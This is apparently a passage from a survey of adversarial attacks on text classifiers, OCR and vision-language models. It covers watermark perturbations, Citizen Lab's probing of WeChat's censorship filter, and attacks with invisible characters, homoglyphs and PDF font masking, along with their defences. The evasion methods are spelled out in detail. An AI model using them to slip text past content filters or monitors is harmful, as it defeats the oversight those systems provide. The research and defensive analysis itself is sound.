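The film review mentioned earlier, which originally scored 0.91, was a 43-word notice of the swashbuckler *On Guard!* that called it "a whole lot of fun". In the altered picture, Tesseract read "fun" as "junk" and "best" as "mess", each a difference of two edits ("fun" becomes "junk" by changing the "f" and adding a "k"). It also read "world's" as "worst", and read "the" once and "of" twice as "too". The classifier had probably learned to associate "too" with negative reviews, because reviewers complain that films are too long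 or too loud. With these six replacements, Tesseract's output included the phrase "pantheon of too mess too the Swashbucklers", and the score fell to 0.07.

The classifier was a logistic regression, so the formula given earlier converts its probabilities into sums of word weights. A probability of 0.91 corresponds to a sum of about +2.3, and 0.07 to about −2.6, so the six new words lowered the sum by 4.9. Because the classifier adds up word weights, testing words one at a time predicts their combined effect well. A neural network also responds to combinations of words, so the ranking in step 3 is only approximate for that kind of model.

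The procedure also worked on the neural network that Song and Shmatikov had trained on IMDB film reviews. They needed to change only 1% to 2% of the words to push the score for the correct label below 0.01. For the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews, which the logistic regression scored, they had to change 30% of the words on average to get it below 0.1. The neural network was the more accurate classifier and took fewer changes to fool, but the two sets of reviews differ too much for a fair comparison.

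### What the falls to 5% and 0% measure

For the full test, with real pictures and Tesseract, the researchers selected 250 reviews from each dataset. The classifiers' accuracy fell from 100% to 5% on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews and to 0% on the IMDB reviews. Accuracy started at 100% because the researchers picked only reviews that the classifiers had scored correctly. They had already confirmed that the word replacements would fool the classifiers if Tesseract output them as planned.

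The results therefore show how well the attack still works after the text is turned into a picture, not how often it would succeed on a review chosen at random. Tesseract produced the planned text at rates of 92% and 88.7% for the two sets, and even imperfect output often flipped the score.

Changing the topic that a program assigned to a text was somewhat harder. The researchers trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into atheism, religion, graphics and space, then tried to move 250 messages into a wrong topic of their choice. The classifier put 86.3% of the resulting texts in the chosen topic. Some moves took extensive rewriting, such as those from religion to space, which changed about a third of a message's words on average.

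They also tested poisoning by replacing part of the Rotten Tomatoes training data with altered reviews and retraining the classifier, which became less accurate. But the altered reviews had lost 87% of their original words on average. The retraining also used the altered texts directly, and Tesseract was checked separately on 300 pictures, where it output the planned text 91.3% of the time.

### Where the calculation stopped working

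Song and Shmatikov's white-box method needs the full code and weights of its target, and they reported that the finished pictures worked poorly on other OCR software. The pictures didn't fool the older version of Tesseract, which classified separate letters. They didn't fool OCRopus either, although its neural network is similar to the target's, because OCRopus first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. This removes nearly all the faint grey marks the attack depends on.

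Printing was another obstacle, because a change has to be much stronger to survive printing and scanning than to work in a digital file. The researchers printed and scanned a picture of "superiority" that Tesseract then read as "inferiority", but the change was plainly visible and about five times as large as in the digital version. Most changes of that strength made Tesseract reject the picture. It also rejected a picture of "implicitly" with a smaller change than most successful attacks used, so an attacker can't assume that Tesseract will accept any change below a fixed size.

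A developer can't easily train the weakness away. The usual remedy is to add altered pictures, labeled with the correct answers, to the training data. This is manageable for a model that sorts photographs into a few categories, but an OCR model can output any string of characters, so there are far more possible errors to cover. Words like "hire" and "fire" also look alike, so a model that ignored every small difference between words would misread more unaltered text.

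### Hiding the change in a watermark

A few grey specks are easier to notice on a white page than in a busy photograph. In *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, Chen and Xu (2020) tried to put their alterations where readers expect to see marks. People have learned to ignore the pale logo or word such as "secret" that many documents carry behind the text. They also ignore official stamps, which Chen and Xu note are common on documents in Asian countries.

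The program calculated changes from the CTC loss, as Song and Shmatikov's did, but it could alter only the pixels inside a region shaped like a watermark, and each by no more than a fifth of the range from black to white. Within those limits, it searched for the picture most likely to produce the wrong text. One variation started by adding a complete grey watermark, so that the result looked more natural. Another altered only the edges of the letters, which made them slightly bolder, like a fault in printing or scanning.

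The target was an open-source OCR model for Chinese that also used CTC, covered 5,989 characters and read 98.3% of its validation pictures correctly. Chen and Xu took 158 sentences from 1988 issues of the newspaper *People's Daily* and tried to replace one character in each with a similar-looking one of opposite meaning. They then gave the pictures to Tesseract without recalculating anything.

| Where the change was | Target model: planned text | The same after heavy JPEG compression | Tesseract: planned text | Tesseract: any misreading |
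|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the picture | 92.4% | 38.6% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Watermark region only | 60.8% | 46.2% | 19.0% | 88.0% |
| Pasted grey watermark, then altered | 55.1% | 22.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Edges of the letters | 87.3% | 56.3% | 19.6% | 83.5% |

The attack succeeded about a third less often when it confined its changes to a watermark. Chen and Xu attribute this partly to the watermark's fixed position in the middle of the picture, which limited where the program could make changes. Altering the edges of letters was almost as effective as altering the whole picture, and it survived compression best. That matters on social platforms, which routinely compress pictures.

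The Tesseract results differ from Song and Shmatikov's, whose pictures didn't transfer to other OCR programs at all. Tesseract misread more than 80% of the sentences in every version, but it output the planned text at most one time in five. Chen and Xu don't report a test with random specks of the same strength, and they suggest that Tesseract may simply be unable to handle noise. If so, much of the misreading had little to do with the calculation.

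In their test, a plain watermark that wasn't computed to mislead the software still caused the Chinese model to misread 37.9% of the sentences and Tesseract to misread 17.1%. An operator therefore can't take garbled text from a watermarked page as a sign of an attack.

Cleaning the pictures first could stop attackers from choosing the false text, but it often failed to recover the true text. Light blurring cut the rate of planned misreadings from 87.3% to about 50% for the edge version. A stronger filter cut it to 2.5%, but damaged the letters so badly that the model misread nearly every sentence. Software for removing watermarks eliminated the planned misreadings, but it also removed so much of the text that even people couldn't read it.

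Chen and Xu also tested two more realistic documents. On a driving licence, a watermark made the OCR software misread two characters of the number, so the output could have pointed to another person's record. In a paragraph from a Chinese company's annual report, a watermark made it misread every revenue figure. Later that year, *FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020) reported a faster version that succeeded in every case, with 60% less change to the picture and 78% fewer rounds of calculation on average. It extended the method to full-colour watermarks and other languages, but the attacker still needed full knowledge of the model.

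Song and Shmatikov do not report asking readers whether they noticed the changes or could still read the text, and neither do Chen and Xu. Chen and Xu used image-similarity formulas to compare the pictures and otherwise relied on their own judgement of what looked natural.

### How outsiders studied WeChat's filter

All these attacks were laboratory tests on models that the researchers could download. In the same years Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied a filter that was in daily use and whose code it couldn't see. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018) examines the filter on Moments, the part of the Chinese app WeChat where users share pictures and posts with their contacts. Citizen Lab posted pictures from an account with a foreign phone number and checked a minute later whether an account registered in mainland China could see them. WeChat hid banned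 pictures from mainland users without telling the person who had posted them.

The researchers therefore learned only whether the picture was visible from each test. Song and Shmatikov's method couldn't work here because it needs the model's weights. The black-box methods of the time didn't help either. According to Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata, in *An analysis of automatic image filtering on WeChat Moments*, even the least demanding needed the model's scores for its top few answers.

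The researchers instead guessed which steps the filter might contain and made pictures whose text would become unreadable at a particular step. Most OCR programs, for example, begin by converting colour to shades of grey. A person can easily read a coloured word on an equally bright grey background, but after the conversion, the word and background are the same shade. Programs can calculate brightness in several ways, so Citizen Lab tried three common formulas with six colours of text. Pictures made with one formula got past the filter in all six colours, while the filter caught those made with the other two in most colours. Citizen Lab then used the successful formula to make 150 pictures containing banned phrases, and WeChat filtered none of them. The filter evidently converted pictures to grey with that formula or one very close to it.

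A failed evasion could also reveal how a program worked. Some programs turn every grey pixel black or white according to a single cut-off for the whole picture. To test for this, the researchers put pale text beside a large black area, which should push the cut-off so far that the text turns white. This hid the text from a browser version of Tesseract but not from WeChat, so WeChat apparently didn't use a single cut-off.

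Citizen Lab also filled the strokes of characters with small squares or tiny letters instead of solid ink. Many OCR programs build each character from connected patches of ink, and this pattern gave them many patches to combine. WeChat missed the text in 23 of 25 pictures with squares and in all 25 with letters. Citizen Lab concluded that WeChat's OCR probably did assemble characters from patches. But a neural network that had never seen such lettering might also fail, so the results are weak evidence of how the filter worked.

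WeChat's filter was easier to evade because it blocked a picture only if the OCR output contained every part of a banned combination. One combination was the Chinese words for "dispute", "Shinzo Abe", "island" and "Japan", so if OCR misread any of the four, the picture stayed up. Of 876 combinations that WeChat had blocked in group chats, only 309 triggered the filter when they appeared in pictures. Citizen Lab found that WeChat used a different list for pictures than for chat messages, so OCR may have read many of the others correctly. The list for pictures included some coded names, such as "Winnie" together with "leader", a reference to jokes that compared President Xi Jinping to Winnie the Pooh.

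### Pictures the filter matched without reading

WeChat also blocked pictures with no text in them. Citizen Lab tested whether the software was recognising their subject, such as a particular dissident, or comparing them with a stored list. Tencent, which owns WeChat, sold an image classifier that identified knives in a sample photograph with 98% confidence, and with 99% confidence when the researchers flipped it left to right. When they flipped 15 pictures that WeChat normally blocked, the filter blocked none of them. Flipping did not change the subjects, so the filter must have been comparing each upload with specific banned pictures.

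The picture comparison still caught 11 of the 15 pictures after the researchers reversed the colours, and 13 after they reduced them to black and white. Blurring defeated it fairly easily, which suggested that it depended on the edges of shapes. Its weaknesses therefore differed from those of the OCR filter. Flipping a picture to evade the comparison was least useful for the kind of post that OCR was meant to catch, because flipped text is hard to read, while a flipped photograph keeps most of its meaning.

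Both methods took several seconds, which was acceptable for Moments but too slow for chat. Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This 2* (2019) explains how WeChat filtered chats without delaying messages. WeChat's server calculated each incoming file's hash, a short code that changes completely if any part of the file changes, and looked it up in an index of banned files. If the hash wasn't there, the server delivered the picture and queued it for OCR and visual comparison. If either check found banned content, the server added the hash to the index. A banned picture with a tiny, invisible change to its file got through once, but the server blocked the same file when the researchers sent it again seconds later.

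To find out which type of hash WeChat used, the researchers exploited a known flaw in MD5, an old type, that allows someone to construct two different files with the same hash. They used about five hours of computing time to make a matching pair from a banned picture of the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo and their own group's logo. After they sent the picture of Liu, WeChat blocked the logo too.

The discovery also led them to correct their earlier conclusion that WeChat filtered group chats less than Moments. They had sent many pictures only once, and those first attempts had put the pictures on the index. When they repeated the comparison with 111 banned pictures, WeChat blocked 109 in group chats, 109 on Moments and 36 in one-to-one chats. Anyone who tests such a system from outside risks the same mistake, because each test can change what the system does next.

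A match did not indicate a picture's tone. Using Qzone, another Tencent service with a similar blacklist, Citizen Lab found 212 different banned pictures, of which 75 concerned the Chinese government. Some were hostile cartoons, but others were neutral, such as a Euronews screenshot about an Italian artist's giant portrait of Xi. Five came from an article in the nationalist *Global Times* that attacked dissidents abroad. An analyst who counted blocked pictures as criticism of the government would have misclassified that article.

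WeChat's OCR examined chat images after a delay, so a user who altered a banned file could get it to a friend, but the OCR could still find the banned words afterward. The delay was long enough to deliver a message, but it would not have protected the message from an agency that wanted to read it.

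## Misspellings, look-alike letters and invisible characters, 2017 to 2022

Monitoring software reads typed posts without OCR, so anyone who wants it to misread one has to change the post's words or its stored characters. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers tried both, using misspellings and synonyms, which readers can see, and changes to character codes that left the text looking the same on screen.

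### Ranking words by their effect on the score

DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler, three programs from 2018 and 2019, rank the words in a text by their effect on a classifier's score, then alter the top-ranked words until the classifier changes its label. DeepWordBug and TextBugger mostly misspell the words, while TextFooler replaces them with near-synonyms. All three can work without access to the classifier's internals, but they need its scores.

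Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, explain how TextFooler ranks words. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the original label falls:

*I*(*w*) = *F*(*X*) − *F*(*X* without *w*).

Here *X* is the text and *F* is the probability the classifier gives the original label. The logistic regression described earlier gave "Great work, Commissioner Iverson: you ruined the harbour" a 0.73 probability of being negative. Deleting "ruined" lowers this to 0.23, so the word's importance is 0.50. Deleting "great" raises it to 0.90, for an importance of −0.17, and deleting any other word changes nothing. When a deletion changes the label, as with "ruined", TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's importance, which moves the word further up the ranking.

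TextFooler then tries to replace the top word. It collects up to 50 words with similar embeddings and keeps those that are the same part of speech. A second program compares the meaning of the old and new sentences, and TextFooler discards any word that changes it too much. If any of the remaining words change the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If none do, it makes the replacement that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word. In the example, replacing "ruined" with "wrecked" would change the label. The classifier has no weight for "wrecked", so the replacement has the same effect as deleting "ruined", although the complaint still means the same thing.

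Jin and colleagues tested the program on 1,000 randomly chosen texts from each of several collections. BERT, a Google language model that they had trained further for each task, was the hardest classifier to fool.

| Reviews | Average length | BERT's accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
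| IMDB film reviews | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp business reviews | 152 words | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |

Song and Shmatikov started with texts that their classifiers scored correctly, but the TextFooler figures from before the attack include BERT's ordinary mistakes. An older convolutional network did worse than BERT. Its accuracy on the IMDB reviews fell from 89.2% to zero when TextFooler changed 3.5% of the words.

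These results count as evasion only if the altered text means the same to a person. Jin and colleagues report that human judges still labelled the altered texts correctly and found them grammatical and similar in meaning to the originals. But the film review sentences the judges read had been altered to fool an older network, not BERT. The program that compared meanings scored the short reviews altered for BERT at only 0.65 on average, where 1 is identical, and the long IMDB reviews at 0.86.

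Words with similar embeddings aren't always synonyms. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports better results than TextFooler's, but also reports that some of its candidate replacements weren't synonyms of the original words. If a program changed "The new harbour is costly" to "The new harbour is precious", it would turn a complaint into praise, even though a thesaurus may list the two adjectives together.

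Synonyms are also of little use for hiding a name, because a name like "Iverson" has none. A misspelling can hide the name, but readers notice misspellings. Other researchers therefore looked for ways to change a word's letters without making the word harder to read.

### Letters that look alike

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, built VIPER ("visual perturber"), a program that goes through a text and randomly replaces each character, with probability *p*, with one that looks similar. It never queries the classifier, so people could use it on posts that someone else's system monitors.

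The researchers compiled the replacements in three ways. In the first, they drew each character as a 24-by-24-pixel image and looked for characters with similar images. In the second, they used the official Unicode descriptions, so that "a with grave" could replace "a". In the third and simplest, they chose one accented form of each letter by hand.

Six people with native or near-native English then tried to type out the original sentences. They made no mistakes in 75% of the sentences with hand-picked accents and 72.5% of the unaltered ones, so the accents seem to have made almost no difference. When VIPER replaced 80% of the characters, readers recovered at least 93% of them on average, whichever replacement method was used. Replacements chosen by picture were the hardest to read, partly because they could turn an "h" into a "b". They also changed digits, which were especially hard to recover.

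Software did far worse, with performance falling by as much as 82%. Eger and colleagues tested programs that predicted pronunciation, labelled parts of speech, divided sentences into phrases and detected toxic comments. They didn't test name recognition or sentiment measurement, although detecting toxic comments is similar to measuring sentiment.

They also tried three remedies: giving the model information about each character's shape, training it on altered text, and using rules to restore the usual letters. All three helped substantially, but none brought performance back to its level on clean text.

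A post full of stray accents looks odd to people, and a filter could search for that pattern. Swapping a letter for a homoglyph can leave no such sign. A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different Unicode code. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", for example, look identical in most typefaces. Swindlers used similar tricks long before researchers studied them. In July 2000, somebody used the address "paypaI.com", with a capital "I" for the final "l", to collect passwords from PayPal customers.

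### How a hidden character makes a known word unknown

A zero-width character is present in the stored text but takes up no space on the screen. In the invented post below, ∘ marks one such character. The classifier is the same logistic regression as before, in which "ruined" has a weight of −2.2 and the other three words have weights of zero.

| Step | Ordinary post | Post with one hidden character |
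|---|---|---|
| On the screen | Iverson ruined the harbour | Iverson ruined the harbour |
| In storage | Iverson ruined the harbour | Iverson ru∘ined the harbour |
| After splitting at spaces | Iverson, ruined, the, harbour | Iverson, ru∘ined, the, harbour |
| After vocabulary lookup | Iverson, ruined, the, harbour | Iverson, UNK, the, harbour |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The lookup fails because the vocabulary entry for "ruined" has six character codes and the altered word has seven, so the program treats the word as unknown. With no evidence either way, the sentiment classifier then gives a probability of 0.50. A hidden character inside "Iverson" would not change the score but could remove the post from the commissioner's record.

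If "ruined" has a hidden character after "ru", a program that splits text into word fragments may produce "ru", an unknown unit and "ined". A program that splits text into single characters and drops the ones it can't recognise will remove the hidden character, which restores the word.

### Hateful tweets and twelve commercial services

Pajola and Conti measured these differences in their own models before testing commercial services. They trained six sentiment classifiers on a collection of 1.6 million tweets, then inserted hidden characters into the negative words of about 75,000 negative tweets. With one hidden character per negative word, the two neural networks that processed whole words misclassified about 37% of the tweets as positive, up from 6% or 7%. The error rate of a network that processed single characters and had a marker for unknown characters rose from 7.6% to 12.5%, and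 to 21.3% when a hidden character separated each letter from the next.

The attack failed against a similar network that dropped unknown characters. The network's error rate fell from 5.3% to 3.7%, although dropping the hidden characters should have restored the original text and left the rate unchanged. Pajola and Conti don't explain the decrease.

For the commercial test, they started with 1,430 tweets from a research collection of hate speech and kept the 1,094 in which VaderSentiment found a negative word. They sent these to 12 services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft in three versions. The services gave these median scores for negative sentiment or toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1:

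| Service at the time | Original tweets | One hidden character per negative word | Hidden characters between all its letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google, sentiment | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IBM, sentiment | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft, sentiment | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Google Perspective, toxicity | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator, offensive content | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

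The other six services were four translators and two IBM tools that inferred emotions and personality from text. Microsoft's translations of the altered tweets differed most from its translations of the originals, and Amazon's differed least. In one case, Google translated "I wanna kill you" into Italian as "ti voglio bene", roughly "I love you".

Pajola and Conti concluded that the hidden characters affected all of the 12 services except Amazon's sentiment tool. Eight were strongly affected, and the three weakly affected were Amazon's translator and the two services that looked for toxic or offensive content. Pajola and Conti counted any visible change in the distribution of scores as an effect. With hidden characters between all the letters, at least half of the tweets still scored 0.86 or more on Microsoft's Content Moderator, so a platform that flagged everything above 0.5 would have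 caught most of them.

The tweets also suited the method, because all of them contained an openly negative word that a simple tool could find, and the attack worked by hiding it. A sarcastic complaint about the harbour might contain no such word to hide.

The attackers could make a tweet look less negative, but they couldn't choose a new label or a particular wrong translation. In a weekly count of posts about Iverson, such a change would typically move a complaint to neutral rather than turn it into praise. Pajola and Conti suggested that terrorists could use this method to hide the content of web pages from counter-terrorism software.

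The researchers told all four companies about the problem when they submitted the paper, so the figures describe the services before the companies had a chance to fix them.

### Four ways to change stored text

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied hidden characters along with three other changes that readers can't see or are unlikely to notice:

- **Invisible characters** split a word or add unknown units to it.
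- **Homoglyphs** replace a letter with a look-alike that has another code.
- **Reorderings** use control characters that Unicode provides for mixing scripts such as Hebrew and English. They can make text that is stored backwards appear in the normal order. In one example, the screen showed the account number 1234, but a French translation gave it as 4321.
- **Deletions** add a letter followed by a backspace character. The screen shows neither, but the program processes both.

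Some of these changes may not reach the model. Copying text from a screen usually loses deleted characters, so an attacker has to send the stored codes directly. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that a messaging app corrupted the reordering characters while the researchers composed a text message, so they tested only invisible characters and homoglyphs.

Boucher and colleagues chose the positions of the changes with differential evolution, a search method that needs only the model's outputs. The program starts with 32 random candidates, each a list of numbers that sets where to make the changes and which characters to use. In each round, it makes a new candidate to compare with each old one. It combines three other candidates as *a* + *F*(*b* − *c*), where *F* is a fixed scaling factor, and mixes the result with the old candidate. The new candidate replaces the old one if it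 fools the model at least as well. After at most ten rounds, the program returns the best candidate.

This takes up to about 350 queries per text (32 at the start and 32 in each round), which is easy with a paid online service. Someone who can't query the monitoring system has to find changes using another system and rely on them working on both. There is some evidence that changes transfer this way. Those the researchers found with Google's translator also damaged Microsoft's translations, and vice versa.

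The researchers allowed up to five changes per text. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the share of toxic sentences that an IBM classifier detected by up to 75%. In one example, the classifier's estimate of the probability that "You are a coward and a fool" was toxic fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. The researchers also compared their hidden changes with DeepWordBug, TextBugger and three other visible methods on a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. With ten changes, the hidden method caused errors about as often as the visible ones.

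### Sentiment and names in *Bad Characters*

For sentiment, Boucher and colleagues used a publicly available model that assigns one of six emotions to a text. They altered 500 texts to try to make the model output each emotion in turn. With five changes, the most successful technique produced the chosen emotion up to 79.2% of the time. For names, they used a BERT model that was then the default name recogniser on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They tried to make it produce each of its four labels on 500 texts, and succeeded up to 90.2% of the time.

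Both figures overstate the effect of the changes. The chosen emotion was sometimes the correct one, so if the model labelled the original text correctly, that counted as a success without any change. In a similar test with three labels, the researchers expected about a third of attempts to succeed with no changes.

Another problem with the name test was that it counted a success if the recogniser gave the chosen label to at least one unit anywhere in the text. "Iverson ruined the harbour" already contains a person, so an attempt to produce the label "person" would succeed even if the recogniser made no mistakes. An attempt to produce "place" would succeed if the recogniser called the harbour a place and still found Iverson. The 90.2% figure therefore shows that a few changes can disturb a name recogniser, but it doesn't measure how many names an agency would miss.

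Invisible characters can defeat some programs, but they had no effect on either model or on IBM's toxicity classifier. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the tokenisers discarded them or that the training data had contained them. If the tokenisers did discard them, this normalisation blocked the attack, whether or not it was designed to.

The study found that Perspective and the Google and Microsoft translators were all vulnerable to some of the changes. Pajola and Conti found weaknesses in the same three services at around the same time. Both teams reported the problems to the companies, so neither result shows how the services perform now.

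### Hiding text from searches

Hidden characters can also make a document hard to find. Boucher and colleagues searched Google for "The meaning of life" and got about 990 million results, but the same search with 250 invisible characters added returned none. In principle, a search for ordinary words may also miss a document that has hidden characters among those words. The researchers give the example of a dishonest company that hides bad news in its financial filings from the specialist search engines that stock analysts use. A person who opened the filing would still see the bad news as usual.

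In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later reported that they could manipulate results on Google, Bing and an open-source search engine. Their method puts matching hidden characters in a document and a query, so that the altered query brings up the altered document. An attacker can spread disinformation this way by persuading people to copy the altered query. In his thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), Boucher still described the technique as effective against current commercial search engines. He submitted the thesis in December 2023, well over two years after the first tests. This is the closest thing to a later check, but it concerned search, not sentiment or name recognition.

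Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, applied the *Bad Characters* method to software that checks claims against Wikipedia. They altered the sentences that confirmed or refuted a claim so that the software would fail to retrieve or use them. It would then tend to return a verdict of too little information. The attacker must be able to replace text in the source. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, but changing another organisation's private archive would usually require a breach.

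### PDFs with one text on the page and another underneath

A PDF file can also show people one text while software extracts another. The file stores a code for each character and often contains its own font, which holds the shape to draw for each code. People see the shapes, while a program that extracts the text usually reads the codes. In 2017 Ian Markwood and colleagues showed that an attacker can do this by supplying a font with the wrong shapes, a technique they called content masking.

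Suppose a file stores the name "Ellison", but its fonts display "E" as "I", the first "l" as "v", the second "l" as "e" and the "i" as "r", so the page shows "Iverson". The attacker needs at least two fonts because the same stored letter must appear as both "v" and "e". A monitoring program that extracts the text will add the document to Ellison's record, and neither name contains a spelling mistake that might arouse suspicion.

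Content masking draws clear letter shapes but stores false character codes, roughly the opposite of the protest typeface ZXX. Markwood and colleagues demonstrated it against a plagiarism checker, software that assigned academic papers to reviewers, and the search engines Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. As with the commercial services above, these results show what was possible at the time.

Content masking, unlike a hidden character, lets the attacker choose the exact false text. But it works only in formats that carry their own fonts, which excludes ordinary social media posts because the platform chooses the typeface.

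### What normalisation repairs and what it damages

The simplest defence against invisible characters is to delete them before tokenisation. Pajola and Conti tried this with VaderSentiment, and the cleaned tweets had the same distribution of scores as the originals. An operator can also score each post before and after cleaning and check any whose score changes.

Deleting invisible characters is fairly safe in English, which rarely uses them, but some other languages need them. Persian uses one in many ordinary words to stop two letters from joining. If a Persian vocabulary stores words in that form, deleting the character makes a known word unknown, just as inserting one does in English. Deletion also splits some emoji, such as a family made of several figures joined by an invisible character. If an application can't discard these characters, Boucher and colleagues suggest adding them to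 the model's vocabulary.

Reorderings need a different repair, because deleting the control characters would leave the stored text backwards. The program has to work out the order in which the characters appear on screen and store them in that order. It must make an exception for right-to-left scripts, or it will reverse ordinary Hebrew and Arabic words. Deletions are easier to handle. A program can carry out each backspace or flag the post, and Boucher and colleagues saw few legitimate uses for such characters in a model's input.

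Homoglyphs are the hardest to normalise. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) tried the same four kinds of change on GPT models with program code. It describes two tables published by the Unicode Consortium, one of characters meant to look the same and one of characters that people often confuse. A program can use such tables to replace each unusual character with its common counterpart, so that "Iverson" with a Cyrillic "о" becomes plain "Iverson".

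In multilingual text, the same replacement can change real words. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, is made up of three letters that look like Latin ones. Converting them all produces the English word "cop", so a complaint about litter may look like one about the police. A more careful program converts letters only in words that mix alphabets. It leaves the Russian word intact but misses fake English words written entirely in letters from another alphabet.

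Removing accents would undo VIPER's simplest changes but causes similar problems. In French, "pêcheur" means fisherman and "pécheur" means sinner. Without accents, the words are identical, so a sentiment program could treat a report about the harbour's fishermen as an accusation.

### Reading the screen instead of the codes

Optical character recognition (OCR) can replace separate rules for each kind of change. The program draws the text as an image, reads the image with OCR and passes only the result to the next stage. The image shows only what a person would see, so invisible characters have no effect. OCR also works against content masking in PDFs, because it reads the shapes on the page instead of the character codes in the file.

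Boucher and colleagues tested this on the English-to-French translation model they had attacked, with 500 altered sentences for each type of change. They resolved the control characters, drew the sentences in one typeface and read them with a version of Tesseract trained on that typeface. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. Tesseract misread homoglyphs more often than ordinary letters, so the protection weakened as the number of homoglyphs grew.

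The defence also damaged ordinary text. The model's translation score on unaltered sentences fell by 6.2% because OCR sometimes misread them. A monitoring agency that ran every typed post through OCR would bring back errors such as "lverson" with a lowercase "l", which typed text had avoided. For posts that mix scripts, the OCR program would have to recognise every script, and its accuracy can differ widely between them. An agency could limit the damage by using OCR only on posts that contain suspicious characters, but it would need a reliable way to find those posts.

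*Invisible Threats* (2023) describes a poisoned OCR model, trained to add invisible characters to its output when an image contains a particular pattern. The visible text is correct, so a person who checks the output notices nothing, but the next program receives the same kind of altered text as in the Zero-Width attack. An operator who uses OCR as a defence therefore needs to filter its output.

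Hidden changes are easy to detect once somebody looks for them. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues published an online tool that checks pasted text for them, and a monitoring agency could run a similar check on every incoming post. If an English post had several invisible characters inside the word "Iverson", the agency would have reason to send it to an analyst, who could easily read the complaint. In Persian, where invisible characters also have ordinary uses, the agency would first have to separate those uses from suspicious ones.

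## Vision-language models that read images of text, 2023 to 2026

Tesseract and similar programs converted an image into characters, and other software analysed the text. A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and produces text, so one model can do both jobs. An analyst can give it the screenshot of the harbour post and ask for a transcription, or ask directly whether the writer is criticising Commissioner Iverson. These models make different mistakes from older OCR programs, and researchers have had to find new ways to cause them.

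### Reading by predicting the next word

The neural version of Tesseract computed character probabilities for narrow strips of a line, so its output could never have more characters than the line had strips. A vision-language model first converts the picture into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that each describe part of it. It then writes its answer one unit at a time. The probability that it writes text *y* for picture *x* is

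*p*(*y* | *x*) = Πₜ *p*(*yₜ* | *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*, *x*).

Each unit *yₜ* therefore depends on the picture and on everything the model has already written.

A vision-language model's preference for likely text helps it read damaged letters. If a smudge makes "ruined" look like "ruincd", the preceding words "Commissioner Iverson: you" make "ruined" far more likely. But the same preference can produce errors that look correct. If the smudge covers the commissioner's name, the model may fill in a more common surname that fits the sentence, and the analyst will see no garbled letters that suggest a mistake.

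The model can also get stuck repeating a sentence. Once it has written the sentence twice, a third repetition becomes more likely, and it may continue until it reaches its length limit. The model also stops when it produces an end marker, and if the marker comes too early, everything below that point in the image is missing from the output.

### The attempt to fool DeepSeek-OCR from outside

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to trigger such failures in DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses a page of thousands of text tokens into hundreds of visual tokens. Anyone can download the model, but they treated it as a black box, using only the text it returned. Most earlier black-box methods needed more, such as a confidence score or a label from a fixed list.

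An attacker who sees only text needs some way to measure progress. Sun and colleagues compared each new transcription *a* with the original one *b*, using the formula

*ρ*(*a*, *b*) = 2*M* / (|*a*| + |*b*|).

The vertical bars stand for the number of characters in each text. To find *M*, a program finds the longest run of characters the two texts share, looks for more shared runs on either side of it, and adds up the lengths of all the runs. "Iverson" and "lverson" (with a lowercase L) share the six characters "verson", so their similarity is 12/14, or 0.86. "Iverson" and "Ellison" share only "son", which gives 6/14, or 0.43. Identical texts score 1.

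The next problem was to find out which pixels to change. Testing every pixel separately would take millions of queries for a single step. The researchers instead generated a random pattern *u* of faint changes to the whole page, then submitted one copy with the pattern added and one with it subtracted. Suppose the first copy gives a similarity of 0.96 and the second 0.98. Adding the pattern does more harm to the transcription, so the program moves the page in that direction. Because a single random pattern is a poor guide, it averages the results of *q* patterns:

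*g* = (1/*q*) Σ [*L*(*x* + *huᵢ*) − *L*(*x* − *huᵢ*)] / (2*h*) · *uᵢ*.

Here *L* is the score the attacker wants to lower and *h* sets the strength of the pattern. The attack then changes the pixels in the direction opposite to *g*, within a fixed limit. With four patterns per round and at most 20 rounds, it needed no more than 181 queries per page. But a pattern provides no information if both copies produce the same text, which can easily happen when JPEG compression removes faint changes.

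On one of DeepSeek-OCR's official demonstration pages, the transcription grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411 as the model repeated a sentence about children in a classroom, then began to output parts of its own instructions. The transcription's similarity to the original fell to 0.0571. On another demonstration page, the researchers tried to make the model write a particular phrase. The model never wrote it, but its output shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151.

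The attack failed in the formal pilot, which used different pages. Success required at least one output with a similarity of 0.05 or less, and none of the nine completed pages met that threshold. Targeted rewriting also failed in the available runs on Chinese pages, where the transcription didn't change.

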